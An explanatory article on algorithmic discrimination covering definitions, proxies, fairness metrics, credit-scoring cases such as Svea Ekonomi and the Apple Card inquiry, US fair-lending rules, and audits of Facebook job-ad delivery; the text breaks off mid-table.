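# Discrimination by AI systems: personalised outputs, biased training data and the problem of definition

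## What discrimination means, and how a model trained on data sorts people

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when a computer system that scores, ranks or answers people individually puts some of them at an unjustified disadvantage because of their sex, race, age, disability or a similar trait. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sort applications, courts to estimate who will reoffend, and hospitals to pick patients for extra care. Although each person gets an individual result, the results can disadvantage one group, often without anyone intending it. Birhane's encyclopedia article *Algorithmic Bias* (2026) defines a broader concept, algorithmic bias, which includes any unjust, inaccurate or otherwise unequal performance that varies with the attributes of a person or group. Whether a given inequality is also discrimination depends on the definition of discrimination,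 which neither philosophers nor lawmakers agree on.

### Telling apart and treating worse

In its older, neutral sense, "discriminate" means to tell things apart. A wine taster discriminates between vintages, and a spam filter between junk and ordinary mail. Every predictive model discriminates in this sense, and a lender that wanted to treat all applicants identically would not need one.

Discrimination has a narrower sense in morals and law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* begins by defining it as suffering a disadvantage because of a trait one has. An employer who fires a woman out of dislike for women meets this definition, but on a literal reading, so does a restaurant owner who turns away Scorpios. Many philosophers therefore restrict the traits to socially salient ones, meaning those that shape how people treat each other across many areas of life. Barocas,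 Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, illustrate the point with Amazon's free same-day delivery. In many American cities in 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. Amazon replied that it had based its decisions on cost and efficiency and that race was not a factor. The three authors remark that there would have been no similar outcry if the system had favoured ZIP codes ending in an odd digit.

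It is harder to say why discrimination is wrong, when it is wrong. The obvious explanation is that it does harm. The woman loses her job, and many such firings together keep women as a group worse off. But most people would still feel that the employer wronged her even if she found a better-paid job at once and never learned the real reason, and the firing did not affect the position of other women. A defender of the harm account can reply that losing that job was a harm whatever came afterwards, or that a general rule against such firings prevents harm even if this one did none.

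The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful. On his view, the employer gave the woman's interests less weight than a man's, and her sex was no reason to do so. This explains well why the harmless firing was wrong, but it makes an act's permissibility depend on the employer's motives, which some moral philosophers think affect only how much a person is to blame. Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, instead judges an act by what it publicly expresses, given the history of the group affected. Her critics answer that a demeaning message is not obviously wrong if it hurts nobody and nobody meant it.

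Another complaint is that the decision-maker generalised unfairly, judging a person by the record of a group she belongs to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* sets out several versions. Some would forbid only inferences from certain groups, since it may be impossible to avoid statistical reasoning altogether. Others would require finer-grained statistics. Eidelson would allow generalisations even about race and sex, so long as the decision-maker also considers how a person's own choices set her apart. Frederick Schauer argues instead that fairness can mean ignoring differences between people, as when airport staff scan every bag although passengers differ in risk.

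These accounts apply differently to software, because a scoring model has no attitudes. Anyone who holds the disrespect view must look for the wrong in the people who built, bought or kept the system, perhaps in their failure to check whom it hurt. In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen argues that a system which disadvantages a group without using group membership is morally bad when and because it causes harm, and that unequal statistics between groups are not bad in themselves. This view suits machines better than it suits the employer in the example, and Thomsen accepts that there may be reasons other than harm why such a system is bad.

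### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination law restricts treating people differently on the basis of listed traits, such as sex, race, age or disability, which are called protected characteristics. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what the demand for fair algorithms leaves undecided, compares two such lists. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has an open list, covering any ground "such as" sex, race, social origin, language, religion, political opinion, property, disability, age and sexual orientation, among others. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which governs lending, names race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age.

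Direct discrimination (disparate treatment in American terms) is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination (disparate impact) is applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who dismisses everyone under five feet ten. The rule does not mention sex, but far more women than men lose their jobs because of it. If the employer is a fire brigade and the work requires that height, the rule may be justified.

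Both direct and indirect discrimination can be intentional or unintentional. A manager with an unconscious bias against women can discriminate directly without meaning to, while a manager who picks the height rule to keep women out discriminates indirectly on purpose. People disagree about whether indirect discrimination is discrimination in the moral sense. Eidelson thinks it is not, but defends the legal ban as a useful way to reduce inequality. Hellman thinks it is a distinct wrong, because a rule that builds on the effects of earlier injustice compounds that injustice. The dispute matters for software because much of the disadvantage there arises through inputs that look neutral.

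### From past records to a score

A predictive model is built from records of people whose outcomes are already known. For each past borrower, a lender's records contain inputs (income, debts, earlier loans) and a target, which is what the model is meant to predict, such as whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches for the formula that best reproduces the targets from the inputs. Given a new applicant's inputs, the formula returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The lender chooses a threshold and approves everyone who scores above it.

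In their chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the ideal score as a "statistical lookup table". In symbols,

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

where X stands for the inputs, Y for the target, and Y = 1 means that the outcome occurred. For every combination of inputs x, the table holds the share of people with that combination who had the outcome. Their example is diabetes. The score of someone who is 1.76 metres tall and weighs 68 kilograms is the frequency of diabetes among people of that height and weight.

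Such a score is personal only in that it is calculated from a person's recorded inputs. Two people with the same inputs get the same score, however much they differ in ways the records leave out. A repayment score of 0.8 means that about 80% of past borrowers with the same entries repaid; it does not measure the applicant's inner disposition.

Most cells of a real table would be empty, because twenty yes-or-no inputs make 1,048,576 combinations, more than most banks have borrowers. A learning algorithm therefore has to fill the gaps using people who match the applicant on some inputs but not others. The score is still an average over other people, but it is hard to say exactly which ones. It also rests on the assumptions that new cases will follow the patterns of old ones and that acting on a prediction does not change the outcome. The second assumption fails when a college predicts which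 students will drop out and then helps them to stay.

### A thousand applicants

A hypothetical bank has 1,000 past borrowers, half in group A and half in group B, where group membership is a protected characteristic. Its town has two postcodes, North and South. The bank lent to everybody, so it knows how every loan ended.

| Group | Postcode | Borrowers | Repaid | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
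| A | North | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| A | South | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| B | North | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| B | South | 400 | 240 | 60% |

The bank earns £300 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses £700 on each default. If an applicant repays with probability p, a loan brings in 300p − 700(1 − p) on average, which is positive once p exceeds 0.7. The threshold is therefore 70%. Another 1,000 people then apply, and for simplicity we assume they are exactly like the first 1,000.

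A model with both group and postcode as inputs has four possible scores, the shares in the last column, and three of them clear the threshold. All 500 applicants from group A get a loan, as do the 100 from group B who live in the North. The selection rate, the share of a group that the system selects, is 100% for A and 20% for B, a gap of 80 percentage points. In the South, applicants from A get a loan and those from B do not, purely because of their group, which is a clear case of direct discrimination.

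So the bank deletes the group column and trains the model again on postcode alone. In the North, 400 of 500 past borrowers repaid, which gives a score of 80%. In the South, it was 75 + 240 = 315 of 500, or 63%. The bank now lends to everyone in the North and no one in the South. Group A's selection rate drops to 80%, while group B's stays at 20%, with no one in the group gaining a loan. The gap narrows from 80 points to 60 only because 100 people in group A no longer get loans.

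The postcode is a proxy, meaning a permitted input that carries information about a protected characteristic. Guessing "A" for every Northerner and "B" for every Southerner would be right 800 times out of 1,000. If the bank deleted the postcode too, everyone in the town would have the same score of 71.5% and get a loan. The gap would disappear, but the bank's profit, which was £55,000 with the group column and £50,000 without it, would fall to £15,000. Such drops in profit make lenders reluctant to give up predictive inputs.

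### Why proxies are hard to remove

Real datasets contain many weak proxies. Barocas and colleagues note that visiting Pinterest had a small statistical association with being female in the United States, far too small to reveal anyone's sex. But a browsing history contains many such traces, and together they can predict sex quite accurately. With inputs this rich, a model trained without the sex column can compute practically the same function as one trained with it. Nobody has to program this substitution, because training gives weight to any input that improves accuracy.

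Stanford's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter of course material, describes a simulation of 5,000 people in two groups. One model received each person's group, a measure of their true ability to repay, and a proxy resembling a postcode. Its average predicted probability differed between the groups by 0.105. A second model received only the proxy, and the difference grew to 0.147. The simulation shows that a model without the group column can produce a wider gap, but not that deleting the column widened it, because the second model also lacked the measure of ability.

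Removing every proxy would not work either, because some are also relevant to the decision. The age at which people start to program differs between the sexes, for example, but years of programming also affect whether someone can do a programming job. The law would have to identify which proxies are objectionable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several competing tests. Under one, an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because it correlates with the protected characteristic. The invented postcode would not count, since within group B alone Northerners repaid more often than Southerners (80% against 60%). Hellman's test depends on why the correlation exists, so the postcode would be a proxy if past housing discrimination had pushed group B into the South. American courts have sometimes considered intention. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts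 v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to treat a hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of them men, as a proxy for sex, because there was no evidence that the legislature had adopted it to keep women out.

The broader definition of a proxy, any permitted data that carries information about a protected characteristic, is more useful for examining a system. It leaves open whether using the proxy is wrong, which we cannot determine from statistics alone.

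### Measuring the difference between groups

Selection rates take no account of who would in fact have repaid. For that one has to compare the bank's decisions with the outcomes. The postcode model produces these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 320 | 80 |
| Approved, would default | 80 | 20 |
| Refused, would repay | 75 | 240 |
| Refused, would default | 25 | 160 |
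| Base rate (share who would repay) | 395/500 = 79% | 320/500 = 64% |
| Selection rate | 400/500 = 80% | 100/500 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 80/105 = 76% | 20/180 = 11% |
| False negative rate | 75/395 = 19% | 240/320 = 75% |
| Predictive value | 320/400 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, here repayment. The false positive rate is the share of people without that outcome whom the system selects, which here means the share of those who would default that the bank approved. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses, or the share of those who would repay that the bank refused. Predictive value is the share of selected people who turn out to have the outcome.

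The denominators are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness divides the false positives by everyone the system flagged, which gives a different quantity, one minus the predictive value. What a false positive means also depends on which outcome the designer counts as positive. At this bank, it is an applicant who gets a loan he will not repay, while in a model that looks for fraud, it is an innocent person who gets investigated.

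The bank can defend these figures by pointing out that approval means the same thing in both groups, since 80% of approved applicants in each repay. A critic can answer that the bank turned away three-quarters of the reliable borrowers in group B and under a fifth of those in group A. Both calculations are correct. Computer scientists proved in 2016 that when base rates differ, no imperfect model can equalise predictive value and both error rates at once.

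Equal selection rates appeal to people who think all groups have an equal claim to what is on offer. Barocas and colleagues object that a company could meet this standard by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The second group's hires would then do worse and give the group a bad record. Equal error rates draw attention to who is harmed by the model's mistakes. The usual objection is that, where base rates differ, even the most accurate model will generally have unequal error rates, so equalising them means predicting less accurately than possible for at least one group. A reasonable reply is that publishing error rates by group at least gives developers a reason to collect better data on the group that fares worse.

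Calibration is a property of the score, before any threshold is applied. A score is calibrated if the outcome occurs equally often in every group among people who receive that score. The bank's score of 80% is calibrated because 80% of Northerners in both A and B repay. The score of 63% matches the repayment rate for the South as a whole, but it is not calibrated by group because 75% of Southerners in A repay, compared with 60% in B. The earlier model, which included the group column, matched the repayment rate in every group. Removing the protected characteristic therefore made the model miscalibrated and left most of the selection gap in place.

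Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores if the inputs reveal group membership. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida, and found it close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Calibration is therefore rather weak evidence that a developer took care over fairness. It also does not guarantee equal predictive value, because predictive value is an average over everybody above the threshold. Under the bank's first model, whose scores were all correct, 79% of approved applicants in group A would repay and 80% in group B. The difference can be large when one group's scores bunch just above the threshold.

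The bank might try to reduce the selection gap by lowering the threshold to 60% for group B alone. All 500 members of group B would then get loans, but the 100 Southerners in group A, with the same score of 63%, would be refused because of their group. Regoli and colleagues observe that such a dual standard, though often the easiest way to correct indirect discrimination, is direct discrimination by definition.

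### Where bias enters

All these measures assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. A model can do well on all of them and still reproduce whatever is wrong with the records, because a learning algorithm has no general way to separate knowledge from stereotype. It learns that smoking is associated with cancer in the same way that it learns that girls like pink.

Bias can enter at four points:

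- Who is in the data: Boston's smartphone app for detecting potholes gathered its reports wherever people owned smartphones, which meant wealthier districts more than poor or elderly ones.
- What somebody recorded: Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, study datasets in which the recorded outcomes depart from the true ones at different rates in different groups.
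- Which target the developers chose: arrests are not the same thing as crimes, nor managers' reviews the same thing as good work, and a model trained on the substitute will predict the substitute.
- How people use the system: police officers sent to a district with a high risk score will make more arrests there, and those arrests can go into the data for the next model.

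## Credit scoring: is a judgement from statistics a judgement of the individual?

In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a sparsely populated part of Finland, tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused. When he asked why, the company first said it did not have to give reasons, and then that it had relied on a statistical credit rating. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took his complaint to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which ruled against Svea on 21 March 2018. In a statement published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the ombudsman called the ruling the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending.

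### The Svea Ekonomi decision

Svea checked its own records, a register of payment defaults and a credit score. Neither its records nor the register showed any defaults by the man, so the outcome depended on the score. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes how the score was calculated from age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence. For each group, the system calculated the share of people with a poor credit history, and the higher that share, the fewer points a member of the group received. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. Svea did not ask about the man's income or look into his finances. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

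In *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) go through the tribunal's reasoning on each input. The tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim with a basis in law. But the check had to concern the applicant's own credit behaviour, credit history, income and assets, and a lender could not decide solely from "the behaviour and characteristics of others". The lender could not use sex, because EU law prohibits it as an actuarial factor in financial services. Scoring by mother tongue in effect sorted people by ethnicity, without any compelling reason. On residence, Svea had not shown that general figures for an area prove anything about one resident's ability to repay. The tribunal was more lenient about age, which it thought might be acceptable in assessing young applicants.

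According to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*, the tribunal classed the practice as direct multiple discrimination and set a fine of €100,000, which Svea would have to pay only if it continued the practice. Svea objected that no outside body should define its credit criteria and announced an appeal, but never filed one. EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* records that the ombudsman separately ordered the company to tell the applicant the logic behind the automated decision.

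The tribunal objected both to Svea's use of protected characteristics and to its judging the man by statistics about other people. Taken literally, the second objection would rule out nearly all credit scoring. A missed payment counts against a borrower only because other people who missed payments went on to default more often. The tribunal did not go that far, since it objected to judgements based "solely" on such statistics. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2020), later reminded banks that they may use statistical methods to complement verified information about a customer's income and circumstances, and that they are responsible for the result even if they buy the score from someone else. How much individual information is enough remains unclear.

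### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter about the Apple Card, a credit card underwritten by Goldman Sachs. The bank had offered him a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own property in common. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar experience. Within days the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

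The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, investigated, and its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) cleared the bank of unlawful discrimination. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants using regression, a technique that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while others stay fixed, and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also asked the bank to account for each complaint the bank had received, and the bank cited factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Spouses who shared a bank account often had different credit files, for example because only one was named on the mortgage, or because one held several cards and the other had one. But the department criticised the bank for making customers wait six months before they could appeal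 against a credit limit.

The published report contains neither the regression's coefficients nor a list of the factors held fixed, so outsiders cannot check how far the conclusion depends on them. It could depend on them a great deal. Suppose a lender offers £10,000 to anyone with a long credit history and £5,000 to anyone with a short one. If 80 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women have long histories, the average limit is £9,000 for men and £7,500 for women. Yet men and women with equal histories get exactly the same offer. Sargeant and Magnusson call this conditional statistical parity. In symbols,

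E[score | L, G] = E[score | L],

where L stands for the inputs that count as legitimate and G for group membership. Once L is known, G makes no difference to the average score.

The Finnish and American findings are therefore compatible. In Finland, changing only the man's sex would have changed the decision. Goldman Sachs did not use sex as an input, and the department found no sign that sex affected decisions when credit characteristics were equal. The law does not explain the different results, since neither country lets lenders use sex. The inquiry could not settle whether women have shorter credit histories for reasons that are themselves unjust. Before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, lenders typically required a woman to bring a male co-signer even if she had a full-time job. The department conceded that lawful scoring can perpetuate such inequality. It gave the example of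 payday lenders, who offer small, expensive short-term loans. They seldom report the loans that customers repay, but unpaid ones often appear in credit reports.

### When the statistics are accurate

Svea might have done better to argue that its groups really did differ in risk. The EU's Court of Justice had already dealt with that defence in *Test-Achats*, a 2011 case brought by a Belgian consumer association. A 2004 directive on equal treatment in goods and services barred insurers from setting premiums by sex, but let member states make an exception where actuarial data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The court struck down the exception with effect from December 2012, reasoning that an exemption with no end date would defeat the directive's goal of equal treatment.

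Women live longer than men on average, and the court did not find otherwise. An insurer who ignores this difference will misprice some annuities. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that insurers now have to look for information that is not a protected characteristic and is closer to the actual risk. For a motor insurer, that might be the distance a customer drives.

Estonia's equality commissioner, Christian Veske, applied the same approach to lending in *Soo kui demograafilise tunnuse kasutamise lubatavus krediidiriski hindamisel* (2026), an opinion on whether credit scoring may use sex. A scoring company had admitted that some of its models used age and sex, and a person who had worked on its model said that women received higher scores. The company replied that men and women differ in average payment behaviour, that using sex reduced both kinds of error, and that it only supplied scores and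 made no credit decisions. Veske answered that the scores affect people's access to finance because lenders use them, and that current law does not allow lenders to distinguish between men and women when assessing creditworthiness. He asked lenders to stop using sex, but his opinion is not a court judgment.

Legislators do not apply this principle to every protected characteristic. British law, for example, lets financial firms price risk by age, which the government described as a key factor in the ability to repay a loan. A ban on accurate generalisations about sex therefore needs a justification that does not apply equally to age.

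### A right to be treated as an individual

One possible objection to credit scoring is that it violates a right to be treated as an individual. The tribunal seemed to have this in mind when it complained that Svea had judged the man by others' behaviour. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Schauer doubts that individual and statistical judgements can be sharply separated, because apparently individual judgements also rest on generalisations. A bank manager who interviews an applicant and decides he seems reliable is drawing on experience of earlier applicants who behaved the same way. The manager's generalisation is less explicit than a score, and may well be less accurate. Schauer still thinks there can be good reasons to forbid some accurate generalisations about race or sex, because people tend to give them more weight than the evidence supports and because using them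 can deepen existing disadvantage.

The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen keeps the right to be treated as an individual, but defines it as a right to have decision-makers consider all relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. On this account, Svea's mistake was to ignore the man's income. Svea could reply that his income was not reasonably available, since detailed background checks are difficult when credit is tied to a single online purchase. But the Apple Card application, which was also online, asked for income.

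This definition fits badly with *Test-Achats*. If an insurer already knows a customer's health, job and habits, and sex still improves the prediction, then by Lippert-Rasmussen's standard, leaving sex out would treat the customer less as an individual. He can accept this because he does not think discrimination is wrong because it violates a right to be treated as an individual. But anyone who wants to justify the ban on sex-based premiums by such a right needs to define it differently.

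Eidelson's version, which emphasises a person's own choices, fits the Finnish case better. The applicant's clean payment record was evidence of such choices, and Svea let averages for his sex and language outweigh it. This seems closer to what people resent about such a refusal. Eidelson's version is harder to apply to financial data, though, because they record choices imperfectly. A missed payment may result from illness or redundancy, and never having borrowed is not evidence of carelessness. And since Eidelson allows generalisations about sex, his condition cannot by itself justify the outright ban in *Test-Achats* either.

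### What more detail changes

An invented example helps to show how far a lender can treat people as individuals by collecting more information. The lender has records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. It earns £100 on each repaid loan and loses £900 on each default, so it lends to anyone whose risk of default is below 10%.

| Payment record | Income | Men | Women | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
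| Clean | Steady | 500 | 650 | 4% |
| Clean | Irregular | 200 | 200 | 12% |
| Missed payments | Steady | 200 | 100 | 20% |
| Missed payments | Irregular | 100 | 50 | 40% |

The default shares are the same for men and women in each row. Overall, however, 12.4% of men and 9% of women defaulted, because more men had missed payments. If 2,000 new applicants exactly like these apply, the results depend on what the lender knows about them:

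| Inputs | Men approved | Women approved | Approved, would default | Refused, would repay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0 | 1,000 | 90 | 876 | £10,000 |
| Sex and payment record | 700 | 850 | 94 | 330 | £61,000 |
| Sex, payment record and income | 500 | 650 | 46 | 682 | £69,000 |

With sex as the only input, the lender behaves much as Svea did and refuses every man. When it also uses the payment record, most men get a loan. Once it adds income, sex has no effect on anyone's score, and the lender could delete it without losing money. In this example, collecting better information removes the direct discrimination and raises profits.

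The most detailed model does not remove every possible objection. It still approves 65% of women and 50% of men. Of the 850 people it refuses, 682 (80%) would have repaid. That is more than twice as many as when the lender knew only sex and payment record, because it now also refuses people with a clean record but an irregular income. Their 12% risk of default makes them unprofitable as a group, though most of them would repay.

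One man from that group has an estimated risk of 12.4% when the lender knows only his sex, 6.3% when it adds his payment record, and 12% when it adds his income. The lender refuses him, then approves him, then refuses him again, although only the group it compares him with has changed. More inputs would narrow the group further, but it would soon be too small to give a reliable estimate. In a group of ten past customers, one more default raises the estimated risk by ten percentage points.

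### Similar people, similar outcomes

Computer scientists have tried to state a standard for individuals without relying on group averages at all. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues proposed what is now known as individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar outcomes. For every pair of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

M(x) is the set of probabilities that the system assigns to the possible outcomes for person x, such as a 70% chance of a loan and a 30% chance of refusal. D measures the difference between two people's probabilities, and d measures how different the people are for the purpose of the decision. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, D can be the gap between the two people's chances of approval. If d(x, y) = 0.1, those chances may differ by at most ten percentage points, and if d(x, y) = 0, they must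 be equal.

A lender that uses a fixed threshold breaks the condition that similar applicants must have similar chances of approval. If the threshold is 10%, an applicant whose risk is 9.9% has a 100% chance of approval and one whose risk is 10.1% has none. That is the largest possible gap, though the two applicants are almost identical. To comply, the lender would have to lower the chance of approval gradually as risk rises, and so decide some applications by lottery.

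The main objection is that someone has to define d. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that a regulator, for instance, might set the measure, which should be open to public discussion. But the result in each of the cases above depends on that choice. If d compares income and payment record, the Finnish applicant and a woman with the same finances are identical, and Svea's score violates the condition. If d compares the default rates of their groups, they differ, and the score may satisfy it. The entrepreneur and his wife were similar in household wealth but dissimilar in their separate credit files. The formula can show whether a lender has applied a given standard of similarity consistently, but it cannot supply the standard.

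### How lenders test their models

American lenders mostly test for differences between groups. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how this testing works. Everyone they spoke to at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair-lending team. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and relied on what people told them, so the study is better evidence of the range of practices than of how common each one is.

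In a typical review, staff first remove protected characteristics and obvious proxies from the inputs, and some firms sort variables into red, yellow and green lists. High-risk models, such as those that approve loans or set interest rates, then go through a disparate impact test. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, the selection rate of one group divided by that of another. In the invented example it would be 50/65, or 0.77, for men. Because lenders are wary of collecting data on race, many estimate it from surnames and addresses. Tests usually cover race and sex but not the other protected characteristics, because regulators have not pressed for more. One firm compared its model's predictions with each group's past default rates and treated the model as low-risk if the predictions did not make the disparity worse, which assumes that the past rates are an acceptable standard.

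If a test reveals a disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Such models often exist because training involves random choices, and two runs on the same data can produce equally accurate models that approve different people. Most of the firms interviewed removed one input at a time and retrained the model. A few built thousands of candidates and picked the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance.

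Whether the firm then adopts the alternative is a business decision, and executives can overrule the fair-lending team. One interviewee had heard modellers insist that "a .000001 change in the AUC", a standard measure of how well a model ranks borrowers, was meaningful. Others pointed out that the same firms tolerate losses of several per cent before they retrain an ageing model. Because they fear disparate treatment claims, many firms do not let modellers see data on race or even the test results, so a modeller may learn that a model failed but not why. One firm lets modellers use an automatic bias checker but limits the number of runs, in case they work out the demographic data by trial and error.

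Sceptics of these searches ask when a lender may stop, since there could always be a fairer model one run away. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, answer with a stopping rule. Let U(t) be the gap in selection rates under the best model found after t runs, c the cost of training another model, and b the value the firm places on reducing the gap by one unit. The firm may stop once

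E[U(t) − U(t+1)] ≤ c/b,

that is, once the improvement it can expect from one more run is no longer worth the cost. If a run costs $100 and the firm values a reduction of one percentage point at $10,000, it should stop when the expected gain falls to a hundredth of a point. The firm cannot know the expected gain, so the researchers' algorithm calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability and that the firm could show to a court. On public credit and housing datasets, the true gains fell to hundredths of a per cent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases they were tiny after fewer than ten.

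This suggests that the search takes little effort, at least for repeated runs of one training procedure. It does not rule out a fairer model, which a lender might find by collecting different data or choosing different inputs. The firm also chooses the value of b, so a firm that puts little value on reducing the gap can stop searching almost at once.

### The US rule on disparate impact

The lenders in the interviews did this work mainly because they expected government examiners to ask about it. Several said it would not happen otherwise, and one lawyer warned that testing without a legal duty could create legal risk, presumably because the results could be used against the firm. That expectation has since weakened. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognised disparate impact from 1977 under the name "effects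 test". In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule removing the test, on the ground that the act does not authorise disparate impact claims. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. By then the bureau had dropped disparate impact from its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission followed in August.

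Black and colleagues point out that the rule changes only the regulation, and that courts have consistently read the act itself as covering disparate impact. Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor gives 12 January 2027 as the deadline for the last written arguments. The blog predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court and that the bureau may well win there, because the act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other suit on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National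 Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

For now, an American lender may not use sex in a credit score as Svea did. But if its score disadvantages women through neutral inputs, federal regulators will no longer pursue the lender under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act unless they find evidence that it intended to discriminate.

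## Job adverts on Facebook: a personalised feed that splits by sex and race

People do not know when Facebook has not shown them a job advert, whereas someone refused a loan learns of the refusal and can ask for reasons. Most public knowledge of how Facebook distributes job adverts therefore comes from researchers who bought adverts themselves and counted who saw them.

### How an advert reaches a person

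An employer who advertises on Facebook writes a text, picks an image, sets a budget and defines an audience, such as all adults in one state. It also chooses an objective, for example "reach" (as many viewers as possible) or "conversion" (as many clicks or applications as possible). After that, the platform takes over. Each time a slot for an advert comes free on someone's screen, Facebook's owner, Meta, runs an auction among all the adverts whose audience includes that person. In Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, the winner is the advert with the highest total value:

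total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. The quality score rates the advert's text and image. Meta generally sets the bid too, by spreading the employer's budget over many auctions, and the employer sees none of the three numbers.

Suppose an employer bids £2 per click to advertise a vacancy to 10,000 men and 10,000 women. The model predicts that 2.1% of the men and 1.9% of the women would click, so, ignoring the quality score, the advert is worth 4.2 pence in an auction for a man's attention and 3.8 pence in one for a woman's. If the best rival advert is equally likely to be worth anything from 3.5 to 4.5 pence, the vacancy wins 70% of the auctions for men and 30% of those for women, reaching 7,000 men and 3,000 women. A difference of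 0.2 percentage points in the predicted click rate makes the audience 70% male because an advert that loses an auction, even narrowly, is not shown.

Competing bids can have the same effect without any difference in predicted response. Suppose the model predicts 2% for both sexes, so the advert is always worth 4 pence, but rivals bid slightly more for women, between 3.8 and 4.8 pence. The advert then wins half the auctions for men and a fifth of those for women, and reaches 5,000 men and 2,000 women.

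Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker described this effect in 2019, after a field test with an advert for careers in science and technology. They aimed it at both sexes equally, but more men than women saw it, even though women were more likely to click. They attributed this to other advertisers paying more to reach women, particularly younger ones, so that a system that spends a budget cost-effectively buys more views from men. Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested this explanation in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) by running one advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The share of viewers who were men fell from more than 55% at the lowest budgets to less than 45% at the highest, so an employer with little money can miss women without intending to.

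### Identical targeting, different jobs

Ali and colleagues then held the budget constant and varied the job. They advertised eleven occupations, from lumberjack to doctor, each with five pictures. All the adverts ran at the same time for the same audience, so they faced the same competition. Facebook reports the sex of viewers but not their race. To measure race, the researchers used North Carolina's electoral register, which records it. They uploaded lists of white voters from some regions of the state and Black voters from others, then inferred each viewer's probable race from the viewer's region.

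In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber job adverts, 85% female for supermarket cashier adverts, and 75% Black for taxi driver adverts. The researchers do not claim that job adverts in general show differences this large. About a tenth of views came from outside the chosen regions, which adds some noise to the figures on race.

Ali and colleagues tested whether these differences came from users' reactions to the adverts. They took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but the image file still contained the picture. When the audience was every adult user in the United States, men made up about 60% of the people shown adverts with the invisible "male" pictures and about 45% of those shown adverts with the invisible "female" pictures. Because viewers could not have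 reacted to pictures they could not see, Facebook must have classified the pictures automatically and predicted who would respond.

### Separating skew from skill

A platform could defend the lumberjack result by arguing that more men are qualified for such work. US employment law lets an employer prefer people with qualifications that the job requires, so a skewed audience is not automatically an unlawful one. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed an experiment to deal with this defence. They advertised pairs of real vacancies that needed the same skills, at companies whose workforces differed in their share of women:

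| Job | Company with fewer women | Company with more women |
|---|---|---|
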